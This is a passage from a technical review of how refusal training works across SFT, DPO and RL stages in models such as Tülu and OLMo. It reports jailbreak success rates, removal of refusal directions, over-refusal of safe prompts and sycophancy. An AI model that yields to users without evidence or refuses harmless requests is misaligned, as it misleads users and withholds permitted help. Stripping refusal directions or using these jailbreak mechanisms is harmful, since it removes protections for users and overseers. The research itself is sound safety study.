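The gradient $g = Wp - w_r$ gives the push that would lower the loss fastest if training could move the activation freely. But training changes weights, and the activation moves only as the weights allow. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each entry of the activation. For a small step of size $\eta$, the realized change is

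$$h_{\text{new}} - h \approx -\,\eta\, J J^\top g$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ can stretch the push along some directions and shrink it along others. In the invented vocabulary, prompt A's push is (1.5, −0.3). If $JJ^\top$ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 2, the actual change is proportional to (0.15, −0.6), whose cosine with the push is only 0.43. At the start of SFT, the base model's weights determine $J$, so pretraining affects how the model responds to refusal training.

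Labunets found signs that part of this mechanism is the same for all prompts. A single linear map, fitted to 80 prompts, approximated the gradients at layer 7 from those at layer 15. The approximations had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true gradients, but a relative error of 0.59. A shared map would explain how training on responses with the same first word pushes the middle layers in a common direction. At layer 7, the directions in which the changes varied also depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the response was a refusal. This would be expected if existing features of the prompts determine much of the change.

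One weight matrix is enough to show where such features enter. Suppose a layer multiplies the incoming activation $a$ by a matrix $M$, and let $u_i$ be the push that training on prompt $i$ applies to the layer's output. The training step adds $\eta\,u_i a_i^\top$ to $M$. For any other prompt $j$, the output then changes by

$$\eta\, u_i\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

The new output points along $u_i$, which comes from the refusal text through the later layers. Its size depends on $a_i\cdot a_j$, which measures how similar the model's representations of the two prompts already are.

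Harmless prompts that the model starts to refuse by mistake push back. If $n$ harmful prompts push along $u$ and $n$ harmless ones push equally hard along $-u$, the total change in the matrix is

$$\Delta M = \eta\, n\, u\,(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})^\top$$

The bracketed term is the base model's own difference in means. In this idealized case, the layer responds to the base model's harmfulness direction and pushes its output towards refusal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where harmful requests average (4, 0.5) and harmless ones (0, 0), this update would move the average harmful request towards refusal and would not move the average harmless one.

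This suggests that SFT partly creates refusal and partly reuses what the base model has, with the training text selecting the output and pretraining supplying the features that trigger it. This is an inference from the algebra of one matrix and one balanced step, and Labunets did not test it. Real training takes thousands of steps through many layers, and pretraining also shapes the push $u$, because the later layers carry it back from the output. The inference would explain why base and SFT directions can have a low cosine similarity even though adding the base direction still makes the Tülu SFT model refuse, as Du and colleagues found. Ward and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning for reasoning gave a direction from the base model a new effect.

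### Refusals that spread too far

If the signal that triggers refusal comes from pretraining, SFT should inherit that signal's faults. Probes on base models respond partly to harm and partly to alarming words, so a model that learns to refuse from ordinary data should also refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues found this in three pretrained models that they fine-tuned on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The table shows success rates for 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and refusal rates on XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

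| Model | Attacks that succeed, base | Attacks that succeed, SFT | Safe prompts refused, base | Safe prompts refused, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 17.2% | 62.4% |

In Llama, SFT halved the success of attacks but also made the model refuse ten times as many safe prompts. The ordinary instructions in the training data probably included few requests that sound alarming but are harmless, so the model had little to teach it not to refuse them. The refusal figures for safe prompts come from matching phrases and may be somewhat inaccurate, but the increases are too large to be explained by measurement error.

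The content of the training responses also matters. After SFT on responses that reason about safety first, the same three models refused fewer safe prompts: 42.8% in Llama, 24.0% in Qwen and 0.8% in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction computed after ordinary SFT was longest, relative to the size of the activations, in the middle layers. After training with reasoning, it grew gradually through the network. Labunets's account offers one possible reason, which neither group tested. A response that starts with reasoning doesn't open with a refusal, so the first token no longer has to separate harmful from harmless requests.

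The model in the chemistry experiment learned to refuse harmless questions, which limits how much of refusal the base model's harm feature can explain. Refusal training doesn't need harm as a trigger and can attach refusal to whatever features the refused prompts share. In ordinary safety training, harm may become the trigger only because developers choose harmful prompts and the base model already separates them from other prompts.

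### Small weight changes that act on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined the weights directly. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the objects it applies to, as in "design a cycle" and "design a bomb". Neither the task nor the object alone makes an input unsafe. They trained small networks of about 3 million parameters to carry out the tasks, then trained them further to answer every unsafe input with a single "null" token. They did this with supervised training, DPO and an unlearning method that penalizes the unsafe answer.

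One study compared a weight matrix in the last layers before and after safety training. The change $\Delta M$ responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its outputs lay mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce. The one-matrix calculation predicts this pattern, in which training connects existing input features to a new output.

The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can span at most 192 of 768 perpendicular directions. A random direction would already have about 87% of its length outside them ($\sqrt{576/768}\approx 0.87$). The second half of the finding is still informative because Jain and colleagues also tested an ordinary round of instruction training, and its changes lay outside the original directions much less than those from safety training.

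They also scaled the weight change $\Delta M$ by a factor $\alpha$, giving weights $M + \alpha\,\Delta M$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0, safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

In the network trained with DPO, a single direction came to account for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Every refusal in this artificial language is the same token, so the stable rank of the targets for unsafe inputs is exactly 1. Labunets's account would predict strong concentration here, but Jain and colleagues did not test this by varying the refusals.

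Some unsafe inputs did not activate the trigger. A jailbreak that combined a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 88.1% of the time against supervised training and 31.5% against DPO. Another attack named a familiar task with a symbol missing from the safety data, similar to translating a request into a rare language. It succeeded 100% of the time against supervised training and 96.1% against DPO. The activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of safe inputs, so the weight change had little effect on them. Refusal training therefore works on unseen requests only to the extent that the model represents them like the requests it was trained to refuse.

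Jain and colleagues checked their findings on real models by comparing the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. They measured how much closer each prompt's activation was to the average for safe prompts than to the average for unsafe ones. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models, but not in pretrained Llama 2. Like Li and colleagues' cosine similarities, this measure uses the whole vector, so the lack of clusters in pretrained Llama 2 is consistent with probes working on base models.

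The researchers point out that the Llama comparison also can't isolate the effect of refusal training. Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the weight differences reflect both kinds of training.

### Circuits that fine-tuning strengthens

The best-documented case of fine-tuning that keeps a base model's mechanism involves not refusal but entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and had them complete "Box F contains the". In LLaMA 1 7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from LLaMA 1 7B, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages.

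| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, base model's circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with a compact weight update | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. The circuit was therefore still present after fine-tuning, and its heads did the same jobs in all four models. Goat and FLoat also used extra heads. Their own circuits contained about 175 heads and roughly included the original circuit. When Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of a fine-tuned model's answer-fetching heads and copied them into the base model, the base model matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

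In this report's terms, fine-tuning sharpened the mechanism, because the heads kept their original function. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) nonetheless cites this study among the evidence that fine-tuning often repurposes existing mechanisms.

The finding that fine-tuning strengthened LLaMA's existing entity-tracking circuit may not carry over to refusal. LLaMA already tracked entities correctly two-thirds of the time, and none of the fine-tuning data was designed to teach the skill, so training could improve a working circuit without teaching a new output. Refusal training, by contrast, supplies a new output for every harmful prompt. It is more likely to strengthen an existing circuit in base models that already refuse often, such as Qwen 1.5 0.5B, than in OLMo 2 1B, which hardly refuses.

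Kissane and colleagues studied refusal in LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, the same pair used in the entity-tracking work, which allows a direct comparison. The entity-tracking circuit kept about 97% of its share of performance in Vicuna, but removing base LLaMA's refusal direction from Vicuna did not reduce its refusals. The methods differ, since a set of attention heads can survive training while the direction of their output changes. Even so, conversation training preserved the circuit, while Vicuna's refusals did not depend on the only refusal direction that researchers had found in base LLaMA.

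## Refusal across the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of Tülu and OLMo

LLaMA 1 and Vicuna are the start and end of a training process, so comparing them can't show which stage changed the refusal mechanism. The Tülu and OLMo checkpoints allow comparisons between stages. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Allen Institute's report on Tülu 2, named DPO's effect on refusal as a topic for future work. Results since then suggest that the refusal direction reaches roughly its final orientation during SFT. Later stages mostly change how often the model refuses and how easily researchers can remove refusal.

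### What each stage trains on

Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts for Tülu 3's SFT stage, 11.8% of them from three safety datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 prompts each, and CoCoNot adds 10,983 requests that a model should decline, though not always because they are harmful. The same three datasets supply 63,695 (15.0%) of the 425,145 prompts available for DPO, although models of different sizes used different selections from that pool. Some of these safety prompts are harmless, so the share of training examples that contain a refusal is lower than these percentages.

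Lambert and colleagues built the DPO pairs by collecting responses from Tülu's SFT model and other models and judging which were better. The RLVR prompts are school mathematics questions, harder mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. None of the RLVR rewards depends on whether a response is safe.

OLMo 2 follows the same recipe with more permissively licensed data, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *OLMo-Detect* reports that the SFT data had 939,344 prompts for the 7B and 13B models and 866,138 for the 1B and 32B models. For the smaller set, the developers removed prompts that mention a date cutoff, because training on them had made models open responses with "As an AI language model". Many phrase lists used to count refusals include that phrase, so scores based on them could differ between OLMo 2 sizes for reasons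 unrelated to safety.

OLMo 3 is more complicated, because one base model leads to three kinds of post-trained model:

| Models | Stages after pretraining | What the RL stage uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Mathematics and checkable instructions |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Mathematics and prompts from Tülu 3 |
| OLMo 3 Think | SFT on reasoning, DPO, RLVR | About 105,000 prompts |
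| OLMo 3 Instruct | SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, RLVR | The same RL stage as Think |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | RL only | Separate models for mathematics, code, instruction following and general prompts |

The OLMo 3 Think and Instruct models share their first SFT stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Instruct model then trains on about 2.2 million more examples, with the reasoning removed, and about 260,000 preference pairs. The Think model goes directly from the shared stage to DPO, with about 200,000 pairs. A comparison of base OLMo 3 with the Instruct-SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of supervised training. This can be easy to miss because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts the reasoning SFT as part of the "shared base".

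*Olmo 3* (2025) introduces RL-Zero to study how the base model's data affects reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, so it never trains on example refusals after pretraining. None of its four reward domains is specific to safety, though a reward on general prompts could still favor or penalize refusals.

### Tülu's safety scores fall after SFT

Lambert and colleagues report the average score on six safety tests at each stage, where a higher score is better. The table also gives scores for Meta's instruct models, which were trained from the same base models as Tülu.

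| Size | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

Tülu's safety score peaks after SFT and falls during DPO at every model size, even though DPO also includes safety prompts. In the same stage, the 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, rises from 12.4% to 33.5%. The trade-off resembles the loss of refusal that Lu and colleagues saw during DPO in OLMo 2 1B. The safety score combines several kinds of test, so a 6-point drop may correspond to a larger or smaller change in refusal rate.

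Du and colleagues suggest that Tülu's SFT model is unusually prone to refusing and that DPO reduces this tendency. Tülu's own scores, which follow one model from stage to stage, are consistent with this. One could test it directly by adding the base model's refusal direction to Tülu's DPO and RLVR checkpoints and checking whether it causes fewer refusals than in the SFT model.

### One direction from SFT onwards in OLMo 2 1B

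Labunets ran the removal experiment on every released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, a first round of RLVR, and the final Instruct model. The base model hardly refuses with or without its direction.

All four checkpoints refused nearly all of the 60 AdvBench prompts before any direction was removed, as judged by WildGuard. Removing the SFT model's direction lowered its refusal rate, but removal had a clearly larger effect on the DPO, RLVR and Instruct checkpoints. In the Instruct model, directions from layers 7 to 10 (of 16) worked best.

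The directions themselves changed much less after SFT. At all layers, the directions from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints were nearly the same as the Instruct model's, while the base model's were not. Most of the change therefore happened between the base and SFT checkpoints. The low cosine similarity that Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo 3 7B is consistent with an early change, but it compares only the base and final models, so it can't show when the change happened.

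In Du and colleagues' experiments, removing the direction also had a weak effect on Tülu 3 8B after SFT. The two SFT models differ in size and base model but were trained on largely the same kinds of prompts. Both results suggest that SFT on this data produces refusals that don't depend heavily on one direction.

Labunets's main theory links easy removal to a low stable rank. It doesn't explain why removal works better after DPO, because the stable ranks at SFT and the later checkpoints largely overlapped. Something else must have changed between SFT and DPO, such as the strength of other signals that push the model towards refusing.

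Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which biases the test toward successful removal. The four post-trained checkpoints refused so many prompts that differences in their starting refusal rates would be hard to see. The stages differ in training data, objective and number of updates. Labunets therefore treats the results as descriptive, and the comparison can't establish that DPO itself made refusal easier to remove.

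### What DPO optimizes

DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes relative to that copy. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes $2\ln 2$, and with $\beta=1$ the loss falls to $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$. Lambert and colleagues used a version that divides each log ratio by the length of its response,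 which keeps long responses from dominating.

SFT directly trains the model to make the target response likely, whereas the DPO loss can decrease even when both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Labunets's derivation for SFT doesn't cover DPO, but the same algebra works for the first token of a pair. Let $w$ and $l$ be the first tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, with output vectors $w_w$ and $w_l$. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the model's normalizing constant cancels:

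$$\log p_w - \log p_l = (w_w - w_l)\cdot h$$

leaving aside a constant offset. DPO therefore pushes the last layer's activation $h$ along $w_w - w_l$, whatever words the model currently expects. In the earlier invented vocabulary, "I" has the vector (1, 0) and "Sure" has (−1, 0). If a refusal that starts with "I" is preferred over an answer that starts with "Sure", the push is (2, 0) for every such prompt. SFT's pushes for two prompts had a cosine of 0.97, while DPO's have a cosine of exactly 1.

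Three kinds of pair then have very different effects on the first token:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Push on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal starting with "I" | Answer starting with "Sure" | (2, 0), towards refusal |
| Refusal starting with "I" | Refusal starting with "I" | None |
| Answer starting with "Sure" | Refusal starting with "I" | (−2, 0), away from refusal |

After SFT, Tülu refuses most harmful requests, so many of its own responses in the DPO pairs for those requests will be refusals. If the other model also refuses, DPO can only train Tülu to prefer the better-worded refusal. On harmless requests, a mistaken refusal will usually lose to a helpful answer, which trains Tülu to refuse less. DPO could therefore reduce refusal even though 15% of its prompts concern safety.

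This could explain Tülu's falling scores, and it is easy to check because the preference data is public. Researchers could count the pairs that contrast a refusal with an answer, and how often the refusal is preferred, separately for harmful and harmless requests. They could then train copies of the SFT model on the same data with one kind of pair left out.

### How DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2

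DPO can change what a model writes without removing a representation. Lee and colleagues located vectors in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 medium that promote insults and obscenities, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. They trained it on about 24,600 pairs in which the preferred continuation was ordinary text and the rejected one was toxic. The average toxicity score on the test prompts fell from 0.453 to about 0.21.

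The vectors that promote toxic words were still there after training, almost unchanged in length and direction. DPO had instead spread small changes over many weights. Together these shifted the residual stream so that the neurons responsible for the toxic vectors activated less. Each such neuron adds its vector $v$ in proportion to its activity:

$$\text{output} = f(k\cdot h + b)\,v$$

Here $k$ is the neuron's input vector, $b$ is an offset, and $f$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Suppose $k\cdot h = 1.5$ and $b=-0.5$ before DPO. The input to $f$ is 1.0, so the neuron writes its toxic vector. If DPO shifts $h$ so that $k\cdot h$ falls to 0.3, the input becomes −0.2 and the neuron writes almost nothing, though neither $k$ nor $v$ has changed.

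Lee and colleagues also showed that this is easy to undo. When they made the input vectors of a few of these neurons ten times as long, the toxicity score returned to about its original level. In the example, the input would rise from −0.2 to $10\times0.3-0.5=2.5$.

GPT-2 medium is a base model, so this is direct evidence that preference training can preserve what a model learned in pretraining and change only how the model accesses it. But GPT-2 already produced toxic text, and DPO only had to suppress it. Refusal training has to make the model produce responses that a base model seldom gives, which may need larger changes. Lee and colleagues also applied DPO directly to the base model, whereas Tülu and OLMo models go through SFT first.

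A shift of this kind could reconcile Labunets's two findings, that the refusal direction hardly moves after SFT and that removing it works better after DPO. If DPO moves the activations of harmful and harmless prompts by the same vector $\delta$, the difference in means doesn't change at all:

$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}}+\delta)-(\mu_{\text{harmless}}+\delta)=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

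Suppose a model refuses when a score is above 0, and the score is the sum of a part along the refusal direction and a part from everything else. In a hypothetical SFT model, the first part averages 4 for harmful requests, and the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses almost every harmful request, and removing the direction lowers the refusal rate to 50%. If DPO then lowers the second part by 1.5 for all requests, the model still refuses 99.4% of harmful ones, but removing the direction lowers the rate to 6.7%. The refusal direction, its length and its stable rank are the same in both models.

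This account also predicts that DPO makes the model easier to jailbreak, because a smaller reduction in refusal is enough to make it comply. Tülu's safety scores fit that prediction. To test the account, one could measure how DPO shifts activations on harmless prompts, subtract that shift from the DPO model's activations, and see whether removal becomes less effective.

### SFT, reasoning and ORPO from the same starting models

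The released pipelines change data and objective together. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to isolating the objective by comparing SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's, but the SFT and ORPO directions remained the most similar to each other.

ORPO combines imitation and preference in one loss. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average token probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

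$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the preferred response, and Nguyen and colleagues gave the second term a weight of only $\lambda=0.1$. If $p_w=0.3$ and $p_l=0.4$, the first term pushes up $\log p_w with strength 1, while the second adds only about 0.09 and pushes down $\log p_l$ with strength 0.10. Much of ORPO's training signal therefore comes from SFT, which makes the similarity of the two directions unsurprising and only weak evidence about DPO, which has no imitation term.

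The similarity between directions varied by layer and model. In Gemma 2 9B, all three directions became more similar in layers 13 to 21. The cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen3 8B, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the least convergence.

The models' behavior differed far more than these cosines might suggest. The table shows how often 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded:

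| Model | Starting model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

ORPO also refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than SFT did, between 32% and 34% in all three models, so its resistance to jailbreaks didn't come from refusing more prompts overall. In Gemma, the SFT and ORPO refusal directions are fairly similar, but jailbreaks succeed 13 times as often against the SFT model, so the cosine similarity between refusal directions can't replace a safety test.

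The experiment also cannot show that the preference term caused this difference, because the training data differ. Only a fifth of the SFT models' prompts concerned safety, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently built from the safety dataset BeaverTails alone. ORPO's models may resist jailbreaks better because a much larger share of their training concerned safety. Researchers could separate the effect of the data from that of the preference term by running SFT on only the preferred responses from ORPO's dataset.

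Nguyen and colleagues may also have started from Alibaba's post-trained release of Qwen3 8B instead of its base version. They call it a reasoning model and turn its thinking mode on for one method and off for the others. Their starting Qwen model also refused far more of the safe prompts than the starting Llama and Gemma models did. The evidence about pretrained models is therefore stronger for Llama and Gemma.

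Nguyen and colleagues looked for the layers that affect refusal by replacing activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, one layer at a time, and measuring how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. Late layers had the largest effects for all three training methods. Most models also showed some effect at the first layer, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining embeds harmfulness concepts. But they patched only the post-trained models, and an early effect could mean only that the patched activation carries different words, so it doesn't show what the base model had learned.

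In Gemma's ORPO model, steering by adding the refusal direction lowered jailbreak success only from 3.2% to 2.8%, since few jailbreaks succeeded to begin with. Subtracting the direction reduced refusals of safe prompts from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised jailbreak success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Gemma's reasoning model, adding the direction in layers 22 to 26 cut jailbreak success from 36.0% to 17.2%, but adding it in later layers cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Researchers who steer only one layer when comparing training stages could therefore mistake a change in the best layer for a change in how much the model relies on the direction.

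These steering figures come from single runs on 250 jailbreak prompts. In a separate check, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint. The change from 3.2% to 4.0% is two prompts, well within the noise.

### Reinforcement learning without safety rewards

RLVR affects refusal only indirectly when its rewards concern mathematics or formatting. In its simplest form, the update for one prompt is

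$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where the $y_i$ are several responses that the model wrote, $R_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $\bar R$ is their average. If 3 of 8 responses to a mathematics problem are correct, training pushes each correct one up with strength 0.625 and each wrong one down with strength 0.375. If all eight are correct, every term is zero. For this reason the OLMo 3 developers dropped prompts that the model already solved too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

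A refusal of a mathematics problem would earn no reward, so training would make such refusals less likely, but an instruct model rarely refuses these problems. Most of the effect on refusal must therefore come from weights that mathematics and harmful requests share. In the one-matrix calculation for SFT, training on prompt $i$ changed the response to prompt $j$ in proportion to $a_i\cdot a_j$, the overlap of their activations, and the same factor applies here. Activations for a school mathematics problem and a request for malware partly overlap, since both are instructions in the same chat format, so training on mathematics is likely to have some effect on responses to harmful requests.

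The available measurements show small effects from RLVR in the finished pipelines. Between DPO and the end of RLVR, Tülu's safety score changed by −1.7 points at 8B, −0.7 at 70B and +1.2 at 405B. In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets found directions after RLVR that closely matched those at SFT and later. Lu and colleagues saw larger losses, up to 16.9 points, when they trained early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints to find greatest common divisors. Their model was small, less fully pretrained and trained on a single narrow task, and any of these could make refusal easier to disturb.

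*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that OLMo 3's RL stage has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many RL methods include one, which would indirectly protect refusals. Without it, only the data and the shared weights limit the change, so the model could drift further during RL.

The order of the stages may also matter. In Tülu and OLMo, DPO always comes before RL, so its effects are hard to separate from those of being the first stage after SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists public checkpoints for Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model trained with SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. If removing the refusal direction became more effective at Apertus's DPO stage but not at its RL stage, that would strengthen the case that DPO causes the change.

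### Tracking which requests a model refuses

The average refusal rate can stay the same between checkpoints even if the model refuses completely different requests. For example, an SFT checkpoint might refuse only the first two of four requests and the DPO checkpoint only the last two, so both have a refusal rate of 50%.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated these two things for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user without new evidence. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In each trial, the model reads a short account of a moral situation, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. A user then disagrees, challenges the answer or says something neutral, and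 the model gives a second verdict.

One study measured how much each model yields to a user's opposing opinion, both on average and on each of 240 items. In most models the average tendency was already present before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B it rose sharply within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the later part of pretraining, when the developers added instruction data. Before that rise, a user's opposing opinion increased the probability that the model changed its verdict by 0.24, and afterward by 0.59. The released base model has therefore already been trained on instruction data, so a comparison of refusal should also include a checkpoint from before mid-training.

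The pattern across items formed much later. To measure it, Huang and Cai predicted the final model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint. They controlled for the verdicts that the earlier checkpoint changes even without pressure:

$$I = 1-\frac{\text{error with the checkpoint's pattern added}}{\text{error from the no-pressure answers alone}}$$

If the no-pressure answers leave a squared error of 40 and adding the earlier pattern reduces it to 6, then $I$ is 0.85. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. For Think, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.89 and the DPO checkpoint 0.91. The researchers also compared six post-trained models with their base models, and the base models scored at most 0.15. RL after DPO usually changed little, but OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its final pattern during RLVR.

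Models from the same base also changed their verdicts on different items when given an opposing opinion. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while another model post-trained from the same Llama base removed only 19%. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, a third-party model, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's instruct model.

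With small changes, the method would also work for refusal. For each request, researchers could measure the log-odds of a refusal opening against a helpful one, then subtract the same measure for a similarly worded harmless request. This would work even where Labunets's checkpoints all refuse nearly everything, because refusal probabilities of 99% and 99.99% are almost equal but have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2. The result would show whether DPO strengthens the refusals that SFT taught or changes which requests the model refuses.

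Huang and Cai found that a linear readout of base OLMo 3 7B's activations improved the prediction of the final models' patterns by only 0.07, and that the gain for the 32B models was 0.17 to 0.18. Activations from unrelated models also produced part of this gain. If refusal behaves similarly, a base model could represent harm well, yet its activations could still be of little use for predicting which harmful requests its instruct version will refuse.

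The RL-Zero models were the exception. When the researchers used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the base model scored 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics, 0.91 for code, 0.81 for general prompts and 0.33 for instruction following. RL alone therefore often left the base model's pattern largely in place. With the chat template, however, the base model scored only 0.20 for the general version.

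RL-Zero provides an unusually clean test of which training stage changes the refusal direction. Its models start from the same base as OLMo 3 Instruct but skip SFT and DPO, so they see no example refusals in post-training. Researchers could add base OLMo 3's refusal direction to both kinds of model at the same layer, token position and strength, with random vectors as controls. If the direction works about as well in RL-Zero as in the base model but fails in Instruct, then SFT or DPO caused the failure. Testing the Instruct-SFT checkpoint would show which one.
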